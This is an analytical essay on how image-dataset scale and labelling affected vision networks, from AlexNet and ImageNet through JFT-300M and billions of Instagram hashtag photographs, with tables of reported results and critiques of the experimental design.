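AlexNet's designers used two main methods to prevent overfitting. The first was to vary the training images. They reduced each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, and each time it came up in training, they cut out a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels and sometimes mirrored it. By their count, there were 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions and two orientations, which multiplied the training set by 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048. In 90 passes, the network received at most 90 of the 2,048 versions of any photograph, so it rarely received the same input twice, although the versions were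 very similar. The CPU prepared the patches while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so varying the images didn't lengthen training.

The second method, dropout, applied to the first two fully connected layers, where most of the weights are. At each training step, the program set each of these units' outputs to zero with a probability of one half. A unit could then not rely on any particular other unit, and had to compute something useful in combination with many different sets of units. At test time, the network used all the units and halved their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no figures for how much either method reduced overfitting, but say that without the random patches they would have had to use a much smaller network.

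### Data, computing power or technique

Krizhevsky and colleagues did measure the effect of several other choices. A filter in this table is one shared set of weights in a convolutional layer. Some rows come from the 2010 version of the contest and others from the 2012 version.

| Change | Top-1 error (points) | Top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, using a second GPU | −1.7 | −1.2 |
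| Scaling down a unit's output when nearby filters respond strongly | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Overlapping the blocks of units that the network summarises | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Randomly altering the colour and brightness of training images | More than −1 | Not reported |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Pretraining on 15 million images, with an extra convolutional layer | −1.7 | −1.6 |
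| Removing one of the middle convolutional layers | About +2 | Not reported |

No single refinement comes close to explaining a single network's 8-point lead over the runner-up. The table also has no test that changes only the number of images. The closest is pretraining on all of ImageNet, which lowered top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.6%, but the pretrained network also had an extra layer. Even if the additional images caused the whole improvement, using twelve times as many images removed less than a tenth of the errors.

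The first two ImageNet contests had almost as many images as the 2012 contest, but hand-designed systems gained little from them, so a large data set was not enough by itself. Convolutional networks also did poorly without enough data. On the much smaller Caltech-101 data set, a two-layer convolutional network from 2009 reached 65.5% accuracy, while the best hand-designed system that year reached 84.3%. Combining the images and the network produced a much larger gain than either had alone, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

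The combination required computing power. Understanding AI estimates that the two GPUs trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have, so a week of training would otherwise have taken years. Ciresan's group had already used GPUs to set records on digits and traffic signs, so fast processors were useful even without ImageNet. Technique also helped, partly by saving time. The Toronto group said they could not have experimented with such large networks without units that pass positive inputs through unchanged, which made training faster.

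The contest's training images stayed the same after 2012, but the error continued to fall. Li and Deng put the winning top-5 error at about 3% by 2016, below the 5.1% of a person who took the same test. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the progress up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances. The same 1.2 million images could therefore be used to train a much more accurate network than AlexNet.

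In the 2017 republication of their paper, the same three researchers nonetheless call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". This is reasonable as a claim about timing, because convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s and suitable GPUs were on sale before 2012, but nobody could have trained a 60-million-parameter network for this task on a few thousand photographs. It is less convincing as a claim that data mattered most, since researchers who used other methods had had access to the same images for two years.

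### The part played by a small data set

AlexNet's designers also relied on CIFAR-10, a data set of only 60,000 tiny images. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, argue that it played a significant part in reviving neural networks because researchers could test ideas on it quickly. CIFAR-10 had ten categories, like MNIST, and nearly as many images, so networks for reading digits needed little adjustment to run on it. Its photographs were much harder to classify than MNIST's digits.

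Yoshua Bengio, who worked closely with Hinton, told Souza and colleagues that researchers had found ways to train deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and that Krizhevsky then applied them to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped to organise the labelling of CIFAR-10, doubted that the AlexNet paper would have happened without that dataset. The paper gives both accounts some support, because it used CIFAR-10 to measure how much faster the new units trained and to confirm that scaling down outputs reduced errors, from 13% to 11%.

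Souza and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 76% of the 295 respondents considered CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for deep learning. This is weak evidence, because the survey went only to people who had referred to the CIFAR data sets in their own papers, and fewer than one in ten of them answered.

Their third source of evidence was a comparison of citations to 28,393 papers, adjusted for differences such as the number of authors, the number of references and the share of authors who worked for companies. Papers from 2010 to 2014 that mentioned only CIFAR-10 received about three times as many citations in patents as similar papers that used other data sets. Papers that mentioned ImageNet received about 2.6 times as many. The gap between the two is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. For citations in scientific papers, the ratios were 2.0 and 1.8. After 2014, CIFAR-10's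 advantage in scientific citations disappeared, while papers that mentioned ImageNet still received about 47% more citations than those that used other data sets.

Citations cannot show whether a data set caused an advance, and Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive. They excluded the 23 most-cited papers as outliers, although these probably include some of the most important advances. They did not interview CIFAR-10's creators, and part of their funding came from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation the data set is named after. The interviews and the AlexNet paper are still good evidence that a small data set sped up the network's design. They give no reason to think the network could have learned 1,000 categories from a set of that size.

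### Using ImageNet features for other tasks

A network that has learned to name 1,000 kinds of object might still be useless for anything else. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested this in *DeCAF*. They trained a copy of AlexNet on the contest images, then gave it photographs from another data set. For each photograph, one of the fully connected layers produced 4,096 numbers, and they trained a linear classifier on these, a method called a linear probe.

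| Task | ImageNet features | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 30 training images per category | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Telling species of bird apart | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| SUN-397, naming 397 kinds of scene | 40.9% | 38.0% |

The gains are modest, but the earlier methods for Caltech-101 and SUN-397 combined several hand-designed features, while the new method used a single set of features for all three tasks. On the bird task, accuracy rose to 65.0% when Donahue and colleagues added a program that located parts of the bird's body. The scene result is notable because the contest labels are mostly objects, while the SUN-397 labels are places such as a diner or a mosque.

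The features also helped when training and test pictures looked different. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to recognise office objects in product photographs from Amazon's website, then tested on webcam pictures. It got 52% right with the ImageNet features and 11% with a standard hand-designed feature. In a separate test on Caltech-101, a classifier using the ImageNet features reached 33% accuracy with one training picture per category.

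It is harder to say how much of this came from the labels. Donahue and colleagues beat the two-layer network by more than 20 points on Caltech-101 and attribute the lead to AlexNet's greater depth. But the two-layer network was also trained without ImageNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of ImageNet training. They mention in a footnote that AlexNet with random weights did about as well as traditional hand-designed features, which suggests that the network's design contributed something before any training.

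The trained weights were released with software that could process about 40 pictures a second on an ordinary eight-core computer, so other researchers could benefit from ImageNet's labels without training on ImageNet or owning a GPU.

In 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues published R-CNN, a system that used ImageNet features to locate objects. R-CNN proposed regions of a photograph that might contain an object, resized each region and passed it through a network pretrained on ImageNet. A linear classifier for each category then scored the network's output. The group also fine-tuned the network on photographs from the detection task. Pretraining was especially useful for detection because people had to draw a box around every object in the training photographs, which made large detection sets expensive.

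*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) gives figures for Faster R-CNN, a later version of this system, with AlexNet as its network. After pretraining on ImageNet, it scored 58.3 out of 100 on the PASCAL 2007 detection test. A network of the same design with random starting weights scored 41.3, although that figure comes from another group's experiment. Pretraining on ImageNet therefore added about 17 points on a task with only a few thousand training photographs.

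### How much of ImageNet the features needed

Some researchers attributed the usefulness of ImageNet features to the number of images, others to the number of categories, and others to the need to tell apart similar categories, such as breeds of dog. Huh and colleagues tested these explanations by pretraining AlexNet from scratch on reduced versions of the contest set and fine-tuning it on PASCAL detection and two other tasks. The last column shows how much of the 17-point benefit each version kept.

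| Pretraining data | Images | Categories | PASCAL detection score | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 41.3 | 0% |
| 250 images per category | 250,000 | 1,000 | 54.6 | 78% |
| 500 images per category | 500,000 | 1,000 | 57.0 | 92% |
| All images, broader labels | 1.28 million | 127 | 55.5 | 84% |
| Full contest set | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 58.3 | 100% |

Huh and colleagues describe 500 images per category as half the data, but it is about 39%, because the full set averages 1,281 per category. This makes the small loss more striking. Extra images also helped less as the set grew. Doubling it from 250,000 to 500,000 images added 2.4 points, and increasing it by another factor of 2.6 added 1.3. Adding images raised accuracy on ImageNet itself faster than it raised performance on the other tasks.

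To vary the number of categories, the researchers kept all the images and merged related labels according to WordNet. With 127 broad categories, the detection score fell by 2.8 points and scene recognition fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. Starting from random weights gave 35.7% on scene recognition. With 486 categories, detection fell by 1.7 points and scene recognition by 0.8, but human action recognition improved by 0.6. For both scenes and actions, 753 or 918 categories worked slightly better than the full 1,000.

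Part of the reason is that networks learn finer distinctions than their labels require. AlexNet, trained only on the 127 broad categories, gave similar features to pictures of the same specific kind. When Huh and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours in these features, accuracy on the specific categories was only about 15% lower than after training on them directly. So although the contest's 120 dog breeds were a useful test of fine distinctions, labels that specific helped only marginally in learning features for other tasks.

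These results also show why counting bits is a poor way to judge a pretraining data set. With 127 broad categories, each image's label supplies at most 7 bits, or about 9 million bits over 1.28 million images. The 500,000 images with specific labels supply only about 5 million bits, yet pretraining on them produced the better detection score.

Given a fixed number of images, Huh and colleagues found a slight advantage in having fewer categories with more images in each.

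Huh and colleagues tested whether pretraining helped because ImageNet already contains the objects in the PASCAL test. They removed every ImageNet category that matched one of PASCAL's, which left 771 categories. The detection score stayed nearly the same, so most of what the network had learned was not specific to those objects. In other experiments, adding more pretraining data sometimes made performance worse.

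They concluded that most of the choices researchers had thought critical, including the number of images and categories, made little difference to how well the features worked on other tasks. Training on well under half the images, or on about an eighth of the categories, preserved most of the benefit. But even the set of 250,000 images was 27 times the size of Caltech-101, so the experiment does not suggest that the older data sets would have been enough.

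The conclusion also depends on the network. All the experiments used AlexNet, which by 2016 was much less accurate than the best networks trained on the same images. A network that cannot make full use of 1.28 million images will lose little from training on half of them. Researchers could have tested this with larger networks on the whole of ImageNet, which was more than ten times the size of the contest set, but Li and Deng observed in 2017 that most researchers still pretrained on the smaller set.

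## A hundred million to 300 million automatically labelled photographs, 2015 to 2017

Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that researchers were still training networks on the same million or so ImageNet photographs, even though graphics processors had improved every year since AlexNet and the leading networks had grown from eight layers to more than 100. The main reason Sun and colleagues gave was that nobody had a larger collection with labels that people had checked.

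The full ImageNet had 14 million checked photographs, and some unchecked collections were larger. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) lists 40 million images in Microsoft's Clickture and 80 million in Tiny Images, alongside the 99 million in its own collection. By 2015 Google was also training networks on 100 million labelled photographs that it had not released. Most researchers, however, were still using the same set as before.

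A later Google study, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), suggests one reason why researchers ignored the full ImageNet. A standard training run on the contest set uses about 100 million image presentations. A network trained on the full ImageNet for the same number of presentations did worse on the contest's test than one trained on the contest images alone. It did better only after three or ten times as much training. Anyone who tried the larger set with the usual settings would have concluded that the extra images were useless or harmful.

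### Predicting words from 99 million Flickr photographs

Thomee and colleagues assembled YFCC100M at Yahoo from photographs posted to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under licences that allow reuse. They ruled out only items that users had marked as screenshots or "other". They included as many photographs with a recorded location as they could and chose the rest at random.

About 68.6 million of the 99.2 million photographs have tags, but many tags describe the occasion or the place. "England", "wedding" and "Italy" are among the most common, according to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015). A plate of food in Italy may look much like one anywhere else. The photographs came from 578,268 people, an average of about 170 each. One photographer contributed some 200,000 street scenes, so the total overstates how varied the pictures are.

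In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015), Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues at Facebook trained networks from random weights on this collection. They used the words in each photograph's title, caption and hashtags as labels. They discarded the 500 most common words, such as "the" and "of", and kept the next 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. A photograph had 3.7 labels on average with the shortest list and 6.8 with the longest.

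A few words account for most of the text on Flickr, so a network trained on photographs drawn at random would mostly learn those words. Joulin and colleagues instead had the program pick a word at random, with equal chances for all, and then pick one of the photographs that carried it. If one word appears with a million photographs and another with a thousand, each photograph of the rarer word is picked a thousand times as often as each photograph of the common one. The method also introduces errors. When the program picks a photograph captioned "dog on beach" for the word "dog", it treats "beach" as a wrong answer.

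With 100,000 possible answers, the last layer took four times as long to compute as the rest of the network. The researchers therefore updated only the weights for words that came up in the current batch of 128 photographs, which shortened training from months to weeks.

They first measured how well the networks predicted words for a million photographs kept out of training. The score was the share of a network's ten highest-rated words that accompanied the photograph. AlexNet scored 18.0% with the list of 1,000 words. A perfect network could not have scored above 37%, because photographs had only 3.7 correct words on average. A linear classifier on AlexNet's ImageNet features scored 8.3%.

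The researchers also trained AlexNet on smaller parts of the collection. Word prediction improved substantially as the training set grew beyond one million photographs, about the size of the ImageNet contest set, and levelled off after about 50 million.

Linear probes on seven data sets tested whether the networks had learned anything useful for other tasks. The networks were AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which is deeper and narrower and was much more accurate on ImageNet. The Flickr columns are for networks trained with 1,000 words. The PASCAL scores are average precision and the others are accuracy, all in per cent.

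| Test | AlexNet, ImageNet | AlexNet, Flickr | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | GoogLeNet, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL 2007 objects | 59.8 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 53.8 | 53.2 | 64.0 | 55.6 |
| SUN scenes | 41.4 | 42.7 | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Human actions | 51.3 | 51.7 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| Sports | 86.1 | 86.8 | 95.9 | 87.4 |
| Species of flower | 80.3 | 69.7 | 79.1 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet | 53.6 | 34.9 | 69.9 | 33.6 |

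With AlexNet, the Flickr features roughly matched the ImageNet features on five of the seven tests, although nobody had labelled the Flickr photographs for the purpose. They were much worse on the other two, flowers and ImageNet itself, which both require fine distinctions. The ImageNet features also had an advantage on ImageNet because they were trained on it. With GoogLeNet, the Flickr features were worse on every test, by between 4 and 36 points. So the claim that captions can replace checked labels depended heavily on using AlexNet, the older network.

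Joulin and colleagues suspected that GoogLeNet had too little capacity for such varied data. But GoogLeNet predicted Flickr words better than AlexNet did, at 20.2% against 18.0%, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Captions taught the networks some things that ImageNet did not. Combining the features of an AlexNet trained on captions with those of one trained on ImageNet raised accuracy on indoor scenes from 53.8% to 58.8%. The networks also learned some translation, because French and English speakers attach different words to similar pictures. The French word closest to a given English word in one network's last layer was the correct translation 33% of the time, against 0.3% by chance.

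### How Google labelled JFT-300M

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton and two colleagues, describes Google's JFT collection as 100 million images with 15,000 different labels. (The letters stand for "Joint Foto Tree", according to *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022).) Google's standard network for JFT had already been training for about six months on many processor cores. By 2017 the collection had 300 million images and 18,291 categories, including 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle.

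An algorithm produced the labels from web signals, and Sun and colleagues estimated that about 20% were wrong. For comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Challenge*, labelled each picture with the search query that had found it, then asked three people to check each of 200,000 pictures. At least two of the three accepted the label for 66% of the pictures, and none did for about 20%. The number of good pictures out of 200 ranged from 199 for "tractor" to 24 for "lighter". Google's more elaborate algorithm probably removed some errors of this kind, though the two estimates come from different checks.

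Missing labels were probably a bigger problem than wrong ones. After the algorithm had discarded the doubtful labels, images in JFT-300M had an average of 1.26 labels each. *Information-theoretical label embeddings for large-scale image classification* (2016) reports an average of 36.5 for a Google test set of 14,000 images that people had labelled thoroughly. The hierarchy that adds "fruit" to "apple" would close part of this gap, but the training procedure must still have treated many correct answers as wrong.

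The categories were also very uneven in size. More than 2 million images had the label "flower", but only 131 had "train conductor", and about 2,000 categories had fewer than 20 images each. Unlike Joulin's group, Sun and colleagues describe no step to correct this. They report that the imbalance didn't stop the network from learning, but they didn't compare the dataset with a more balanced one.

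Another possible weakness is circularity. In *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, Li, Jabri and colleagues avoided training on pictures from Google Images because its search engine probably already relied on image recognition. A network trained on its results might partly copy an existing recognition system. The same concern applies to JFT-300M, which is closely related to the data behind Google's image search. Outsiders can't check this because Google hasn't published the images or, as Mahajan and colleagues point out, further details of how it collected them.

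### What the 300 million photographs added

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet with 101 layers. In a ResNet, or residual network, extra connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Fifty graphics processors each worked on batches of 32 images and sent updates without waiting for the others. After two months, the network had completed 36 million training steps, or about four passes through the collection.

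The researchers then fine-tuned the network for several tasks and compared it with one of the same design trained only on ImageNet. They also tried a third version that started its JFT training from ImageNet weights.

| Test | ImageNet only | JFT-300M | JFT-300M, starting from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | 77.5 | 79.2 | Not reported |
| COCO, finding objects | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
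| PASCAL 2007, finding objects | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| PASCAL 2012, assigning each pixel to an object | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| COCO, locating people's joints | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

JFT-300M helped on every task, but the gains were modest for a collection more than 200 times the size of ImageNet. The extra photographs removed less than 8% of the errors on ImageNet.

The COCO result also depends on how long the detector trains on COCO's own images. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained detectors with a 101-layer network on about 118,000 COCO photographs. After roughly 24 passes through the photographs, a detector pretrained on ImageNet scored 41.8 and one started from random weights scored 38.2. After about 72 passes, the scores were 42.2 and 42.7. ImageNet pretraining had therefore mostly made training faster. Sun and colleagues chose their fine-tuning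 schedule using an ImageNet-pretrained network and applied it to all their networks. Longer fine-tuning might have reduced the advantage of JFT-300M too, but they didn't try it.

JFT-300M differs from ImageNet in both its number of categories and its number of images. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the 941 JFT labels that correspond to ImageNet categories and gathered 30 million images that carried at least one of them. They compared these with 30 million images covering all 18,291 categories. After four passes through each set, the COCO scores were 31.2 with 941 labels and 31.9 with 18,291. They concluded that JFT-300M's benefit came from its additional images and that the extra labels mattered little. This agrees with Huh and colleagues' earlier finding from merging ImageNet's categories, although here the images changed along with the labels.

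Deeper networks gained more from the data. On COCO, the 101-layer network improved by 2.3 points, more than the 50-layer network and less than the 152-layer one. *Big Transfer (BiT)* later reported that a 50-layer ResNet sometimes even did worse after training on JFT-300M than after training on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet.

### Was the gain log-linear?

Sun and colleagues also trained the 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Scores for finding objects and for assigning pixels to categories rose by about the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, and had not levelled off at 300 million images. The COCO score was 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million, a gain of about 1.5 points per doubling.

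But because each network made four passes through its images, the networks with more images also trained for longer. The learning rate made the comparison even more uneven, because the researchers reduced it by a tenth every 3 million steps, whatever the size of the subset.

| Unique images | Steps in 4 passes | Reductions in learning rate | Final learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.25 million | 0 | 0.00100 |
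| 30 million | 3.75 million | 1 | 0.00090 |
| 100 million | 12.5 million | 4 | 0.00066 |
| 300 million | 36 million | 11 | 0.00031 |

Networks usually improve when the learning rate falls, because smaller updates let the weights settle. In He and colleagues' experiments, detection scores jumped each time they cut the rate, although each cut was tenfold. Training of the network with 10 million images ended before its first rate cut.

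The published scores can be used to correct roughly for the difference in training time. If the curve is log-linear, the network with 100 million images should have scored about 34.5 after its 12.5 million steps. The network with 300 million images scored 35.0 after 12 million steps, with almost the same learning rates. Tripling the number of images had therefore added about half a point by then, and the other 1.8 points came as training on the 300 million images continued. The additional images may have made that later gain possible, because a network that made twelve passes through 100 million images might have begun to overfit, but the researchers didn't run that experiment.

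The ImageNet result is another reason to doubt that the number of images explains the curve. A network pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs for 5 million steps scored 34.5 on the same COCO validation images, 2.6 points more than the network trained on 30 million JFT images for 3.75 million steps. Cleaner labels, longer training and a learning rate better suited to the task could each have contributed.

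A later group at Google ran the experiment for *MLP-Mixer* (2021) with the number of training steps held constant. Networks made 7 passes through all of JFT-300M, 23 through a random 30% of it, 70 through 10% or 233 through 3%. The group then tested the features on ImageNet with five labelled examples per category. A 152-layer ResNet, twice as wide as the standard one, overfitted on the smallest subset, improved with more images and then reached a plateau. The Mixer, a network without convolution, was still improving at the full size. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) also found that ResNets level off sooner than a newer type of network when the training set grows from 9 million to 300 million images. These tests measured classification from a few examples, so they don't directly contradict the COCO curve, but they show that convolutional networks trained on this collection don't always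 improve log-linearly with more images.

Sun and colleagues thought they had underestimated the value of data at every dataset size, because they had based their settings on experience with a million images and had cut the training short. Gupta (2017) repeated the point in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a post on Google's research blog, and called for tests with a billion images or more.

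*Big Transfer (BiT)* partly supports them. Its researchers found that a network training on JFT-300M could seem to make no progress for eight GPU-weeks (one processor working for eight weeks, or several sharing the work) but improve clearly over eight GPU-months. They trained a much wider 152-layer ResNet for 40 passes and reached 87.5% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for the same design without JFT-300M. The gain was 6.2 points, compared with 1.7 for Sun's group. But on COCO, JFT-300M added only 2.1 points with a wide 101-layer network, slightly less than in 2017. Better training and larger networks had greatly increased the benefit of JFT-300M for classification but not for finding objects.

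### Why the Flickr results levelled off

Sun and colleagues offered two explanations for why results had levelled off in the earlier Flickr study but not in theirs. The first was that JFT-300M draws on the whole web, so its pictures should be more varied than those from Flickr alone, and that its algorithm had removed many bad labels. The second, which they considered more important, was that Joulin's networks were too small to benefit from so many images.

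They tested neither explanation. To test the first, they would have had to train the same network on both collections, and to test the second, they would have had to train AlexNet on subsets of JFT-300M or a ResNet on subsets of the Flickr photographs. Their comparison of networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers fits the second explanation, but all three are far deeper than AlexNet. They also misdescribed the result they were explaining, writing that detection had levelled off with AlexNet or VGG, another early design. Joulin and colleagues had found the plateau in predicting words and ran no detection tests.

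Two years later, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues partly tested the second explanation in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019). They trained AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet on 1, 10, 50 and 100 million of the same Flickr photographs, using tasks that need no labels, such as putting the shuffled pieces of a picture in order. With more images, AlexNet improved little and the ResNet improved much more, which widened the gap between them. Network size is therefore probably part of the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how much the captions held Joulin's networks back, because Goyal's group didn't use them.

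The same study suggests that the choice of photographs also matters. For recognising PASCAL's objects, training on the 14 million ImageNet pictures worked as well as training on 100 million from Flickr. For recognising scenes, one million Flickr pictures worked as well as the 14 million from ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues think this is because ImageNet pictures mostly centre on an object, while Flickr pictures more often show a whole scene.

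Mahajan and colleagues blame the labels for the poor results of Flickr features on ImageNet. They argue that words from captions are less structured than hashtags and so give a network less information about the picture. They didn't train a network on each kind of label to test this.

The two groups' rules for ending training may also have affected their learning curves. Joulin and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and halved it when the error on held-out photographs rose, but kept each rate for at least 10 million image presentations. They stopped once the rate fell below one millionth, which takes 17 halvings and so at least 170 million presentations. That minimum is enough for 170 passes through a subset of one million photographs but fewer than two through the whole collection. Small subsets therefore got thorough training and the largest may have got too little, which would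 flatten the learning curve. Sun's group made four passes through every subset, which would make the curve steeper.

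## Learning to predict hashtags on billions of images, 2018 to 2026

In 2017, Google researchers called for tests with a billion images or more. Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook ran one within a year, training networks to predict the hashtags on public Instagram photographs. Their dataset took much less preparation than JFT-300M.

### Turning hashtags into labels

People use almost anything as a hashtag, so the group kept only hashtags that matched a noun in WordNet, the dictionary that supplied ImageNet's categories. Because hashtags contain no spaces, their program also tried inserting a space at every position, so that #brownbear could match "brown bear". It then merged tags only if they matched exactly the same set of meanings, as #brownbear and #ursusarctos did.

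The group made three lists of tags. The shortest had about 1,500 tags for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest, the longest had about 17,000 for WordNet nouns in general, and the third had the 8,500 most frequent of those 17,000. They found only 940 million photographs with a tag from the shortest list, compared with the full 3.5 billion for the longest.

The training target splits weight equally among a photograph's tags, so #dog and #beach on the same picture get one half each. The group also tried training the network to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for every tag, as Google had done with JFT-300M, but this worked significantly worse. They suspected that the yes-or-no method needs a way to fill in missing labels, which Google had and they did not.

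Some tags were vastly more common than others. On the longest list, #fineart appeared more than a million times as often as #shirtfront. To even this out, the program repeated photographs with rare tags according to the formula

copies = √(t/f), with a minimum of 1

where f is the tag's frequency and t is a threshold. A photograph whose tag is 100 times rarer than the threshold appears 10 times, and one whose tag is 10,000 times rarer appears 100 times. Without the square root, they would appear 100 and 10,000 times, which would make all tags below the threshold equally common. In a test with a billion photographs, both versions raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 6 points compared with leaving the frequencies alone.

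### What the photographs added

The main network was a ResNeXt with 193 million parameters. A ResNeXt is a residual network that splits the filters in its layers into parallel groups. Training it on all 3.5 billion photographs took 336 graphics processors about 22 days, or roughly 20 years on a single processor.

The best result on ImageNet came from a larger network, a ResNeXt with 829 million parameters, pretrained on a smaller collection of 940 million photographs with the short tag list. It reached 85.4% top-1 accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 79.8% for the group's best network trained on ImageNet alone. With ImageNet alone, increasing the network beyond 193 million parameters brought no meaningful improvement, but with pretraining on the Instagram photographs, going from 193 million to 829 million parameters raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4%.

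Some of the 5.6-point gap reflects the group's choice of network. Other researchers had already reached 82.7% without Instagram images by using more refined designs and larger input images, and the lead over their networks was 2.7 points.

The gains also varied between categories. With the 193-million-parameter network and the full collection, accuracy improved on more than 80% of ImageNet's categories, and a fifth of the categories gained at least 10 points.

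Mahajan and colleagues pretrained networks of three sizes on between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion photographs. Accuracy rose almost log-linearly with the number of photographs, and more steeply for larger networks. Between 1 billion and 3.5 billion photographs, however, accuracy rose less steeply, even on versions of ImageNet with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, where it was still well below its maximum.

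Training also lasted longer on larger datasets. The group chose a length for the smallest and largest sets, for example 120 passes over 1.2 million images and 2 passes over 3.5 billion, and placed the others on a straight line between them. The first and last rows of the table are the schedules they give for the long tag list, and the rest are calculated from this rule.

| Unique images | Image presentations | Passes |
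|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 300 million | 86 |
| 35 million | 360 million | 10 |
| 350 million | 960 million | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 2.2 |
| 3.5 billion | 7 billion | 2 |

When the dataset grew from 3.5 million to 35 million photographs, the amount of training grew by only a fifth, so most of the gain must have come from replacing repeats with new pictures. From 350 million to 3.5 billion, training grew sevenfold, so the curve can't be used to separate the effect of new pictures from that of more training. The curve bent while training was tripling, so a fixed amount of training didn't cause the bend. Limited capacity is a more likely explanation, and the group concluded that their networks were too small to fit billions of images well.

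### What the tags taught and what they did not

The choice of tags could matter as much as the number of photographs. In linear probes on the ImageNet contest set, a model trained on 940 million photographs with the short list of tags scored 83.3%. A model trained on almost four times as many, 3.5 billion, with the long list scored only 0.3 points higher, at 83.6%. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing labels to suit the task might be much more fruitful than collecting more images.

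But the short list of hashtags suited only one task. On the 9,000-category version of ImageNet, networks trained with the long list were about 7 points more accurate. On a test of 200 bird species, the short list was better with few training photographs, and the long list was better with more than about 100 million. Testing only on the standard 1,000 categories would have shown little difference between networks that had learned quite different amounts.

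Networks also learned some tags more easily than others. The Eiffel Tower looks much the same in most pictures, but #party can go with almost any scene. The group matched 5,730 tags with published ratings of how concrete people find each noun. The correlation between these ratings and how well a network predicted the tags was 0.43, so concreteness explains some, but far from all, of the difference.

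Hashtags were less useful for locating things. On COCO, pretraining on Instagram raised the best object-detection score from 43.7 to 45.2, but the smallest network gained little or got worse. The improvement was larger when the test accepted a loosely placed box around the object, which suggests that the networks had become better at naming objects but not at finding their edges. For locating people's joints, pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs gave a score of 65.3, compared with 67.0 for ImageNet.

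One possible reason is that a tag such as #dog applies to the whole picture, wherever the dog is. That can't be the full explanation, because ImageNet and JFT-300M labels don't give positions either, and Google's researchers had found that training on JFT-300M made networks better at locating body joints. Most ImageNet pictures do centre on one object, which may help.

The detection results also depended on the fine-tuning settings. Networks pretrained on Instagram photographs needed learning rates 4 to 10 times lower than networks pretrained on ImageNet, and they performed poorly with the usual settings. A comparison that kept those settings would have underestimated the value of the Instagram photographs.

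### Why random mistakes do limited harm

Mahajan and colleagues couldn't measure how many of the hashtags were wrong, so they tested how much additional errors would lower accuracy. They replaced some of the tags on a billion photographs with others drawn at random, in proportion to how common each tag was. Replacing 10% of the tags lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1 point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about 2 points.

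A small example helps to explain this. Suppose 1,000 photographs show hoverflies, which look rather like bees, and the network has no way of predicting which of them have the wrong tag. Only 400 carry the tag #hoverfly. The other 600 could be wrong in two ways:

| Tag | Photographs, if mistakes are scattered | Photographs, if everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| #hoverfly | 400 | 400 |
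| #bee | 6 | 600 |
| Each of 99 other tags | 6 | 0 |

Across the 1,000 photographs, the upward and downward updates to the tags' scores balance only when each tag's predicted probability equals the share of photographs that carry it. Training therefore pushes the probability of #hoverfly towards 0.40 in both cases. If the mistakes are scattered, every other tag ends up near 0.006, and the network's top prediction is correct even though most of its training labels were wrong. If all the mistakes are #bee, that tag ends up near 0.60 and the top prediction is wrong. Training on ten times as many photographs with tags in the same proportions would not change either result.

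Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how far this can go. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each of them. With m classes, the share of images that carry the right label is

1/(1 + α) + α/(m(1 + α))

and each wrong label has a share of α/(m(1 + α)). For MNIST's ten digits and α = 100, the right label has a share of 10.9% and each wrong one 9.9%. A convolutional network trained on these labels still read 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network reached 70% top-5 accuracy with five.

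They also made the mistakes less random by favouring particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, accuracy on MNIST hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, which matches the hoverfly example. It made little difference whether the favoured label was a digit that networks easily confuse with the right one.

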